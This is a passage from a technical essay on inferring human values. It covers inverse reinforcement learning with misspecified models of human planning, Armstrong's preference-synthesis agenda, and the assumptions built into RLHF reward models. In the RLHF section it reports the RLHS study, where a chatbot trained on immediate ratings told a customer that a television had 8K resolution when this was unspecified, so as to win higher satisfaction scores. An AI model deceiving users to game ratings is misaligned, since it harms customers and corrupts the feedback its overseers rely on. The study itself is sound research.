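Their condition is *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, increasing the reward for an option never makes a person turn back towards the alternatives: someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. The formal condition also sets a minimum curvature c, which measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls as the assumed reward moves away from the best fit. If both the person and the model satisfy it,

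$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^{*} \rVert^{2} \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{*} \,\Vert\, \tilde{\pi}\big) \right]$$

The left side is the average squared error in the numbers that describe the reward function. The right side contains the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the person's real behaviour π\* and the behaviour π̃ that the model predicts from the true rewards. This divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. The bound on the error is proportional to the divergence. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.02, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.14.

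The bus example shows what counts as a small error. If Mara's real β is 0.5 and the model assumes 1, the model predicts from her true rewards that she takes the bus on 88% of evenings. The real figure is 73%, so the divergence is about 0.08. If she misjudges the walk by 20 minutes, the model predicts 27%, and the divergence is about 0.46. The false belief that reversed her ranking was therefore a large error by this measure. A misjudgement of two minutes would have shifted the inferred gap by only 0.2 units.

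Hong and colleagues tested the optimistic result in simple grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They gave simulated players various biases and also derived a natural bias from recordings of human players. In both cases, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward. The results are encouraging, but landing a spacecraft has a clear goal that the players share.

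The bound assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which Hong and colleagues adopt to keep ambiguity separate from misspecification. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption. My example with 990 and 1,000 units works only because many reward functions fit equally well, so assuming that ambiguity away also removes the mechanism behind the worst-case theorem. Skalse and Abate add that the distance between two sets of numbers can mislead, since tiny rewards and their exact negatives are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. They also point out that nobody has established whether strong log-concavity usually holds, and Hong and colleagues themselves describe a simple navigation problem where it fails.

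*Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct model of a biased person with inference that assumes Boltzmann rationality, in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving simulation. Assuming Boltzmann rationality made inference much worse. But a model with the right kind of bias and the wrong strength often did much better than the Boltzmann model, and for a short-sighted driver, even a model with the wrong form of short-sightedness did better. This suggests that in practice, an observer gains a lot from knowing that Mara discounts the future too steeply, even without knowing how steeply.

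The theorems for wrong discount factors don't contradict this, because they rule out a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, while the experiment measures success on particular ones. It is less clear whether the theorems or the experiment describes a whole human life. *Human irrationality* starts from simulated people whose bias the experimenters programmed and therefore know. Nobody can look up whether Mara's mistake is her evening cigarette or her morning regret. Skalse and Abate also leave open whether a similar theorem applies to hyperbolic discounting, in which preferences can reverse as a reward approaches. Mara's inconsistency over the cigarette is of this general kind.

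### Which idealization parameters are the dangerous ones?

In extrapolation, the counterpart of the constant β is how consistently an idealized Mara takes the option she already favours. The designer of her idealization needn't worry much about that setting.

The dangerous planner errors concern what Mara believes her actions will cause and how she weighs the future. They correspond to the improvements that extrapolation proposals most often recommend, which are learning more facts and gaining traits such as patience and self-control. CEV includes both. Mara's behaviour doesn't fully reveal her beliefs, either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what an observer can infer about an agent's whole model of the world, including its beliefs about cause and effect, and about what the agent might therefore do in new circumstances.

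If someone extrapolates Mara's volition by inferring her reward function and then giving it to a perfect planner, the misspecification theorems apply directly to the inference. Comparing reward functions using the planner's discount factor doesn't avoid the problem, because Skalse and Abate's result holds whichever discount factor we use for the comparison. If the reward function is right, a slightly wrong setting in the planner does less harm. Suppose we know that, compared with taking the bus, walking home gives Mara a reward of -3 now and 4 later. An idealized Mara who gives later benefits a weight of 0.74 takes the bus, and one who gives them 0.76 walks, but under either weight the options differ by only 0.04.

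No such calculation is available for the order in which she learns things or the company in which she grows up, because these have no counterpart in a single person's planner. Nobody appears to have proved a comparable theorem about idealization operators. One obstacle is that a misspecification theorem compares the inferred reward function with a true one, but for an idealizing subjectivist there is no true answer independent of the operator's output to compare it with.

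A theorem about sensitivity would require less, because it could bound how far Mara's idealized values move when somebody changes one setting slightly, without establishing which values are correct. But it would require a measure of the change's size that doesn't depend on its effect. Adding one novel to a reading list of ten thousand books looks like a tiny change, but in Carlsmith's example it determines who gets the $10,000.

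## Can the assumptions be learned, asked for or averaged over?

Designers would rather not specify by hand where Mara's planner goes wrong or which books belong in her idealization. A machine might instead learn people's biases from examples, or find out what Mara wants by asking her and examining her brain. If neither works, it could keep several assumptions and act on their average.

### Choosing from a list of biases

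Evans and colleagues' program infers a person's biases along with her preferences and beliefs. It assigns each a uniform prior over a limited range and computes which combinations make her observed route likely. It can detect that someone gives in to temptation, but only because its designers included temptation among the possible biases.

The priors also affect the answer. For the agent who chose doughnuts two times out of three, the probability that she preferred the café rises above 0.59 if the designers give very noisy choices a lower prior probability. If they leave temptation out, the program infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise.

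Evans and colleagues checked the program's answers against people's judgements. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 27 (54%) thought that the agent preferred the café, but a majority of another 50 might easily have thought otherwise. In a further experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations of a single route. The program and the people agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, and both rated false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. This is good evidence that the program's inferences about routes resemble people's. It doesn't show that people's inferences are correct, and Evans and colleagues themselves wanted to replace human judgement as the standard.

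Researchers have since become much better at inferring beliefs and preferences together, but they still need to restrict the possibilities beforehand. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust, whose survey covers both, still called IRL ill-posed because many reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

### Learning the planner itself

A list of biases will always be incomplete. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that models impatience as the only bias might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

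Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the whole planner, using a neural network that takes a maze and a reward function and returns a set of moves. They either trained the network to match a demonstrator's moves and then held it fixed while adjusting the reward function, or adjusted both together. Theorem 1 implies that this can't work without further assumptions, so they always assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar mazes. They also assumed either that they knew the rewards in some of the mazes or that the demonstrator was close to optimal. In the second case, they started with a network that imitated an optimal planner.

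They tested these methods on twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, each with and without random noise. They scored each method by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function.

| What the method assumes about the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plans alike in similar mazes, with known rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
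| Plans alike in similar mazes, and is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Is optimal | 67.0% |
| Plans alike in similar mazes, and nothing more | 2.6% |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour best. With an optimal demonstrator, it correctly predicted 72% of moves after the walls had changed, compared with 64% for the method that assumed near-optimality. It also scored 2.6% for all twelve kinds of demonstrator, which would make sense if the network had learned to ignore the reward function, like the indifferent planner in the proof of Theorem 1. Shah and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it suggests that degenerate decompositions also occur in practice.

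The learned planner was also less accurate than an exact algorithm. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, and the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss dwarfed the benefit of learning the biases, but their figures support that only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner, which assumed optimality, scored 8.7% when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational and averaged 71.9% over all twelve kinds of demonstrator. So learning the planner was safer when the kind of demonstrator was unknown, even with the networks of 2019.

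*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) goes further and proposes training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. The training tasks are ones where the rewards are known or can be labelled. With this approach, nobody has to describe or even represent a bias.

But somebody has to know the rewards. An experimenter could pay Mara to collect coins in a maze and assume that she wants the money, and her mistakes would then show how she plans in mazes. They might not show how she plans about cigarettes, since people have different rules of thumb for different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Labelling the cigarettes themselves doesn't help. If the labeller gives each one a value of −5, the model learns Reading A, on which Mara's evening choice is the mistake, and if the value is +2.5, it learns Reading B, on which the mistake is her morning regret. *Human irrationality*,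 by Chan, Critch and Dragan, raises this difficulty for any experiment with real people, since the experimenters would first have to find out what their subjects wanted.

The counterpart in extrapolation would be to train a machine on examples of good and bad changes of mind. Labellers could mark Fred's switch to the box with the diamond as an improvement, and a recruit's conversion to a cult as a corruption. The machine would then predict what Mara would want after changes of the good kind. This might work well for factual mistakes, where labellers would mostly agree. But they would disagree about Carlsmith's novel, and there would be no examples of a Mara who has thought for a thousand years. The equivalent of assuming that people plan alike in similar mazes would be assuming that whatever makes a small change of mind an improvement does the same for an enormous one.

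### What mistakes give away

Mistakes can be useful to an observer who understands them. If Mara always chose optimally, she would take the bus every evening whether it was better than walking by 1 unit or by 2. A Boltzmann-rational Mara with β = 1 takes it on 73% of evenings in the first case and 88% in the second, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how strongly she prefers the bus. *Human irrationality* proves that the extra information from such mistakes can be arbitrarily large. In some two-option problems with arbitrarily many possible reward functions, optimal behaviour is the same for all of them, but Boltzmann behaviour is different for each.

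Systematic errors can also make a person's reward function easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible reward functions, so an observer needed two bits of information to tell which one a driver had. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if their reward function gave enough weight to speed, and otherwise merged between two other cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their reward function. The short-sighted drivers' behaviour revealed about one bit, and the far-sighted drivers' almost none. In small random decision problems, every bias except one modelled on prospect theory made behaviour more informative than optimal behaviour at some strength of the bias. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

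All this depends on having the right model of the mistakes. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality was sometimes worse than ignoring the behavior and keeping the prior, so the finding makes the choice of planner more important.

Extrapolation proposals tend to discard this kind of evidence, because they call for repairing the person before asking what she wants. On Reading A, a Mara with perfect self-control refuses the cigarette whether its true value is −5 or −0.05, and only her wavering before the repair would show how close the decision was. Someone extrapolating her could use her behaviour from both before and after the repair. But to interpret the wavering correctly, they would need to know which part of it was weakness, and they had already decided that when they chose the repair.

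### Finding preferences in mental models

Armstrong took Theorem 1 as a reason to look beyond behaviour. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he locates preferences in the mental models people use to think about the world. Someone planning a trip to the cinema may imagine going with a friend or going alone, and judge the first better. Armstrong calls this a *partial preference*. It compares situations that differ in one respect, within a model that leaves out nearly everything else.

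Two people who behave identically could have different mental models, so the observer in Theorem 1 doesn't have this evidence. A machine would still have to work out what the patterns in Mara's brain stand for. Armstrong proposes to test this by prediction. If somebody claims that a pattern represents hunger, but it never helps to predict when she will eat, the claim is probably wrong. That seems a sensible test of what she is thinking about, but it doesn't show that her judgements about it are her preferences. Armstrong counts them as her preferences by definition, and he presents that definition as his choice.

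At any moment Mara has very few such judgements in mind, so Armstrong adds those she would form in response to *one-step hypotheticals*. These are short questions or events that would make her consider something new without changing her much. For example, somebody might ask her whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Only the judgement she forms matters, whether or not she says it aloud. The machine estimates how she would respond to each hypothetical if it were the first she faced that week, so nobody has to put them all to her.

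When a reader asked whether such questions reveal preferences or create them, Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. He describes the method as a minimal extrapolation, a tentative first step towards CEV. The method covers what Mara would think about a new problem, but not what she would think if she were cleverer.

The machine then groups similar partial preferences, extends them to cases Mara hasn't considered, puts them on a common scale and adds them up, weighting each by how strongly she holds it. It gives less weight to judgements about very unfamiliar situations. Armstrong thinks preferences about what sort of person to be are more fragile, so the machine combines them separately, by default in a way that avoids sacrificing any one of them for the sake of the total.

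At this stage, meta-preferences adjust the weights of other preferences. If Mara wishes she were more generous, her generous preferences get more weight. Each meta-preference can refer only to those below it, so none can increase its own weight. Some meta-preferences are about how preferences are combined, such as a philosopher's wish that simple principles count for more. Armstrong has the machine combine these in the standard way, then use the result to adjust how it combines everything else.

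So a method for learning rewards ends up with an idealization procedure inside it, and most of the idealization parameters have a setting.

| Idealization parameter | Armstrong's default |
|---|---|
| Facts | Correct preferences that rest on false beliefs |
| Order of learning | Treat every question as the first one she hears |
| Duration | A short period around the present, such as a week |
| Permitted influences | Brief questions that don't sway her much |
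| Traits | Let her meta-preferences change the weights, from the top down |
| Variation | Add up conflicting judgements by weight |

Treating every question as the first removes the problem of order. The limit on length keeps out Carlsmith's novel, but it also keeps out a year on the malaria ward, so Mara can't learn from any experience that takes time. Armstrong accepts a conditional wish, such as wanting to adopt whatever view a good argument supports, only if a short stream of information could satisfy the condition. Otherwise the novel could be let back in as a good argument.

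In the evening, Mara judges smoking her evening cigarette 2.5 units better than not smoking, and in the morning she judges it 2.5 units worse. If the two judgements have equal weight, they cancel, and the machine has no reason either to take her cigarettes away or to leave them. If her wish to quit lowers the weight of the evening judgement by a fifth, the total becomes 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the machine takes them away. But in the evening she may wish that she fussed less about her health, and if that wish lowers the weight of the morning judgement by a fifth instead, the machine leaves them. The outcome depends on which wish is stronger and on how many of the week's questions are asked in the morning.

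### Do the remaining choices matter?

Armstrong admits the procedure has many degrees of freedom, but he hopes they don't matter much, because every reasonable way of filling them in should avoid disaster. In the Future of Life Institute interview he argues that any method involves a lot of choices, so he would rather write them down where others can see them. He also says that if a slight change to the procedure leads to a disaster, something is wrong with the whole approach.

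In one of his examples, Armstrong is willing to leave open whether a machine should count what someone now thinks about being poor or what she would think if she were poor. Suppose that Mara, who is comfortably off, says that if she were poor she would save before she spent, when in fact she would spend first. Counting her current view might bind her to one she would come to resent. The view she would hold if she were poor might depend on whether she had lost her money through illness, drinking or a bad investment, and a machine could influence that view by influencing how she became poor. Armstrong expects the result to be acceptable either way.

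Armstrong's hope is most plausible for large disasters. Suppose the procedure combines Mara's wishes for less pain and more independence into a plan to kill everyone else. Her very strong preference against killing people is also in the sum, and it should defeat the plan under almost any weights. No such preference settles the question of the cigarette, though he could fairly answer that neither outcome is a disaster. A more serious worry is that a powerful machine would settle many questions this small, and a lifetime of slightly wrong answers might add up to something Mara would hate.

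To solve this, Armstrong would rather stay near the values people start with than have them reflect on those values until they are stable. He points out in the interview that someone with no preferences, or only a few very simple ones, is perfectly stable, so Mara's values could change a great deal before they stabilized. He also wants to avoid futures in which familiar moral categories break down. For example, he imagines a species bred to want to be slaves, without enjoying it. Our objections to slavery mostly concern coercion and suffering, which normally go together with unwillingness but don't in this case.

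Critics think the agenda leaves its hardest problems in steps it doesn't spell out. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that a machine could extract Mara's partial preferences only if it already understood people much as we understand each other. It also questions relying on the meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. Adding layers of such statements could therefore make the result worse. For instance, a wish to be perfectly consistent may sound harmless, but a machine might discard half of somebody's values to satisfy it.

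Extending preferences to new cases is another hard step. One commenter on the agenda values positive conscious experience but has no idea which physical systems have it, and doubts that ordinary machine learning could find out. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, and said the problem belonged to the earlier step of working out what people's concepts refer to. In the discussion of *Some Comments*, the source of the binary-number example, its author also gives an example about health. Two people may both want to stay healthy and agree about every case a doctor has ever seen. If they can later replace their organs with machines, the one who meant feeling well may accept, while the one who meant keeping a certain kind of body may refuse.

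A reader replied that the machine could ask Mara. It would generate every reasonable way of extending her preferences, look for cases where they disagree, and ask her about those cases until few possibilities remained. This could settle what she means by health, but it would not help the machine choose between Readings A and B of the cigarette, because they agree on how she would answer every question in the morning and every question in the evening. *Some Comments* also expresses doubt that people are reliable about distant futures, where they contradict themselves and say things to protect their self-image.

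Armstrong's later work concentrates on this step. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, describes it as taking a concept and extending it sensibly to changed circumstances. Physicists did this with mass when they learned about relativity, and a program that recognizes hot dogs must do the same with an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. The interview also discusses whether such extensions are unique. Physicists could check theirs against experiments, but we have no comparable way to check whether willing servitude counts as slavery.

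A commenter on *a theory of human values*, a LessWrong post about Armstrong's approach, thinks that at some point we have to hand control to a framework or a method of reflection specified in advance. That seems right even for a machine that asks people how to proceed, because somebody still has to decide whom it asks, how it asks, and what it does with the answers.

### Inferring values from other values

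Perhaps the machine can fill the gaps by assuming that Mara's values fit together. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that we know a good deal about the preferences of strangers. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this without having seen how the cousin behaves around scorpions, by assuming that the cousin values health, which a scorpion threatens.

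In his main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A simple IRL program might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. A better one would infer that she wants to avoid flu, and would then know something about her attitude to hand-washing and crowded trains. De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for the value V(o) of an outcome o:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The first term is what the outcome is worth for its own sake. Each of the others measures how much the person believes the outcome changes the chances of some further outcome she cares about. Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Then the vaccine is worth 6 units to her, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself.

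This replaces an assumption about how Mara acts with an assumption about how her values relate to one another. De Font-Reaulx supports it with a large body of neuroscience on how brains compute expected value. The assumption seems safe for scorpions and for catastrophes, which threaten almost everything that anyone wants. The inference is less secure in the other direction. Miriam may have had the injection because her employer required it, so the machine needs some assumption about what she wants and believes before it can explain why she had it.

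The formula also doesn't resolve Mara's conflict. Smoking has an intrinsic value of 10 to her. If its impact on her health is −15, the cigarette is worth −5, and if the impact is −7.5, the cigarette is worth +2.5. These are Readings A and B again. We can know that she dislikes smoking *because* she values health without knowing how much she values it.

The formula gives extrapolation a clear way to model improved knowledge. We keep what Miriam values for its own sake, replace her beliefs about probabilities with accurate ones, and recompute everything else. If she had refused the vaccine because she thought it caused flu, the new calculation would favor getting it. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should act on the new result. In his closing example, a person smokes only because he falsely believes it has little effect on his health, and the machine could give him either what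 he wants or what he would want if he knew better. Someone would still have to make that choice even if we knew all of the person's values and how they connect.

### A prior over planners

A machine that can't identify the right planner might give each candidate a probability and choose the action that is best on average. Sensible people treat most uncertainty this way, and it avoids relying entirely on one assumption.

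The machine still needs a prior over planners. Observation usually corrects a poor prior, because some hypotheses predict the evidence better than others. But Readings A and B predict all of Mara's choices equally well, so a machine that starts at 90% for Reading A will still be at 90% after watching her for forty years. The prior is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because observation cannot supply it.

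Giving every decomposition of Mara's behaviour the same probability isn't neutral either, because each one has a negated partner with the opposite reward function. The two rewards cancel in every situation, so a machine that averages over all such pairs is indifferent to whatever happens to her. To get any advice from the average, its designers have to favour one member of each pair. Unlike the choice between A and B, this choice is easy to defend, because nearly everybody would favour the same member.

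### The problem of units

Suppose the designers settle on equal probabilities for the two readings. The cigarette is worth −5 on Reading A and +2.5 on Reading B, so its average value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2.5) = -1.25$$

and the machine should take Mara's cigarettes away. But the size of the units in a reward function is arbitrary. We can multiply every number in Reading B by three, so that the pleasure is worth 30 and the harm −22.5. She makes the same choices as before, provided that any constant like β shrinks to a third. She also pays the same amount to be rid of her cigarettes, because the money is now worth three times as many units too. The cigarette is then worth +7.5 on Reading B, and the average is

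$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(7.5) = +1.25$$

so the machine should leave the cigarettes alone. Neither her behaviour nor the probabilities have changed. In general, if we multiply Reading B by s, the machine takes the cigarettes only if the probability of Reading A is more than s/(s + 2). That is a third when s is 1, and three fifths when s is 3. With a large enough s, even a reading with a probability of 1% wins.

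Nobody would triple one set of numbers without a reason, and the obvious remedy is to match the two scales at a point where the readings agree. But the readings could agree about several things, so the scales could be matched in more than one way.

| How we match the scales | Reading A | Reading B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pleasure is worth 10 on both | −5 | +2.5 | −1.25 |
| The harm is worth −15 on both | −5 | +5 | 0 |

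The original numbers were calculated with the first method, though this wasn't stated. Someone who considers a cough equally bad on either reading could just as well use the second, even if the first seems more natural. Money is a flawed yardstick too, even though Mara has the same amount on either reading, because much of its value to her lies in what it will buy later, and the readings differ on how much later things should count.

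Another remedy is to rescale each reading so that the best available outcome is one unit better than the worst. Whether Mara should smoke then depends on what else is available. Suppose she can smoke, not smoke or have a dinner worth 10 units on both readings. The range is 15 on Reading A and 10 on Reading B, so smoking scores −0.33 and +0.25, and the average is negative. Now replace the dinner with a medical check-up whose later benefit is worth 20 on Reading A but only 10 on Reading B, because Reading B halves the value of more of the future. The ranges become 25 and 10, so smoking scores −0.20 and +0.25, and the average is positive.

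The machine could avoid units by giving each reading one vote. With two readings the vote is tied, and with more the result depends on how finely someone divides them. For example, splitting Reading A into one version for people who crave nicotine and another for people who crave company gives it two votes.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. If that is true of Mara's pleasure and her health, there may be no right exchange rate between them even within a single reading, and Armstrong's weighted sum would face the same difficulty. He hopes to use the exchange rates people already have in their heads, but Mara has a different one in the evening than in the morning.

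The problem is worse when we average over idealizations. Suppose the Mara who has read the novel wants to keep the $10,000, and the Mara who worked on the malaria ward first wants to give it away. To average their wishes, we need a common unit for how much each outcome matters to them. Readings A and B at least describe the same choices by the same woman, but these two Maras are more like different people. If both still enjoy a hot bath, we could use that as the unit, assuming that neither the novel nor the ward has changed how much a bath matters to her. The further the idealization goes, the less the idealized selves have in common to use as a unit. Carlsmith's galaxy-brained self presumably doesn't enjoy baths, and there is no obvious way to weigh its delight in bouncing light against his fondness for happy puppies.

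## Which of these assumptions does preference training of language models make?

Averaging over planners is still mostly a proposal. Developers who train language models on people's preferences usually apply one planner to everybody. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a *reward model* to raters' comparisons between pairs of answers, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

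### Raters as noisy choosers

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer i has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer i to answer j is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that the two models coincide for pairwise choices.

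Developers adjust the scores to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible. If 80 out of 100 raters prefer a short answer to a long one, the best-fitting scores differ by ln 4, or about 1.4 units. Mara's choices between another episode and bed implied the same gap. On the Boltzmann reading, the other 20 raters made a mistake, but they may have wanted more detail.

Using the same β for every question can also distort the inferred rewards. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that some questions are harder to judge than others, and compares using a single β to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Suppose raters pick the correct one of two long proofs 55% of the time, and pick the answer in the right language 95% of the time. The inferred reward gap is 0.2 units for the proofs and 2.9 for the language. The reward model then gives the right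 language about fifteen times as much weight as a correct proof, when raters may only have found the proofs harder to check.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that developers don't need this formula, because a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. The correct proof does still rank first in this example. But developers usually penalize the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, and then the size of the gap between rewards matters too. With a penalty weight of 1, ideal training multiplies the odds of giving the correct proof by only 1.2, and the odds of using the right language by 19.

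If raters usually prefer the worse answer, even the inferred ranking of answers is wrong. Boltzmann rationality allows for many kinds of error, but not this one. Training makes the error worse by steering the language model towards whatever the raters most often prefer. In doing so, it moves from an inferred reward function to a perfect planner for that function, so RLHF idealizes its raters as well as modelling them.

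### Ratings before and after the consequences

A rater who judges advice immediately has to guess how following it will turn out, and the advice can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when raters see a simulated outcome before they judge the advice, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

Liang and colleagues' main setting is an online shop, where a chatbot knows the features of three products and a customer has to ask about them. In one example, the customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option A has it for $1,860 and option C has it for $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't specified. They define the customer's *true utility* as 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase doesn't meet her requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the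 price she paid, so option C scores 1 and option A scores 0.77.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer during training. It compared the service in two shops, either right after the conversations or after learning whether the product it had bought met the requirement. Liang and colleagues compared its preferences with people's in ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority in all ten.

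With immediate ratings, one chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. In the television example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that option B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways.

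| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Collecting more of the immediate ratings wouldn't have helped, because the chatbot had learned to cause the raters' errors, so they weren't random.

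The idealization parameter here is which facts the rater knows. Liang and colleagues set it without input from the raters or the customers. Their theoretical analysis still assumes that the rater is Boltzmann-rational. In terms of Christiano's lookup table, they used a different row of the rater's policy.

What the rater learned also mattered. In most of the experiments, it learned only about the product it had bought. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight presented the $950 one as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it, and learning that its racks were adjustable would not have revealed the cheaper one. They also tested a version in which the rater receives full information.

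Somebody also has to decide how far ahead the rater looks. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor and the last bracket is the range of possible rewards at each step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N is 0, which Liang and colleagues identify with ordinary RLHF. It falls to about 0.05 when N is 50. So beyond some point the duration hardly matters, which is more than anyone has shown for extrapolation in general.

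That result assumes that the consequences don't change what the rater wants. Liang and colleagues also tested a chatbot that recommends online courses. Suppose such a chatbot persuades Tom to study business instead of graphic design, and the course makes him care more about money. If he rates the advice afterwards, he may approve of it only because it changed him. In the shop, the experimenters told the customers what they needed, so hindsight could correct the customers' beliefs without raising this problem. The experiment is strong evidence for giving raters accurate information, as one would give Fred before he chose a box, but it doesn't show whether to rely on Tom's judgment from before or after the course.

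### Simulating a person's considered view

Hindsight simulation uses a language model to stand in for people. A developer might go further and ask a model what Mara would want after a year of careful thought. The answer would depend on how the model represents people's reasoning.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how five language models predict people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. It used 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Results were similar when the model made the choices itself, as a simulated participant.

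Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

Maximizing average payoff is a narrow standard of rationality. Someone who takes a certain $50 over a 55% chance of $100 gives up $5 on average, but she may dislike risk and still dislike it after thinking about it for a year. In that case, a model that predicts she will take the gamble assumes an attitude to risk that she doesn't have.

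Anyone who uses such a model to extrapolate Mara's volition therefore introduces some idealization they didn't choose. The simulation of Mara as she is today is already too much like a maximizer, so comparing it with a simulation of her after reflection may understate what reflection would change. The developer may also mistake the model's default for the result of her reflection.

### Do newer models behave the same way?

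Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. Some later evidence comes from a game in which players choose a number between 0 and 100, and the player closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is a half and the others average 40, a player should choose about 20. Perfectly rational players who expect everyone else to be perfectly rational all choose 0, but nobody did in early experiments. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) found that most language models chose lower numbers than people did and tended to treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do.

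That version also used models from 2024. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick among the models in the published version. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost by playing "too smart". So the tendency to overestimate human rationality lasted into 2025, at least in this game.

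Several studies instead examine models' own choices, with mixed results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning models maximize expected gains by default. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often answer rationally in tasks about beliefs. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, but its choices were less noisy, which means a higher β in a Boltzmann model of the planner.

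Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found a similar mismatch in twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a jar of jam. Describing the purchase as a treat or an upgrade made every model choose the premium version more often than describing it as routine. People do the same, and the theory that Sun and colleagues tested attributes this to attention shifting from price to quality. In the ten models where they could measure such shifts, only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both less sensitivity to price and more to quality. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably make the models less sensitive to context.

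These studies show why matching someone's choices isn't enough. A simulated Mara might buy the expensive jam as often as the real one and then react differently when its price rises. The studies don't settle how well the newest models predict people, since a model could choose differently from a person and still predict her choices correctly. *What People Almost Did* (2026) makes the general point that behaviour underdetermines the reasoning of simulated people in ways that no behavioural benchmark can resolve. This resembles Theorem 1, except that here researchers are trying to recover someone's reasoning instead of her reward function.

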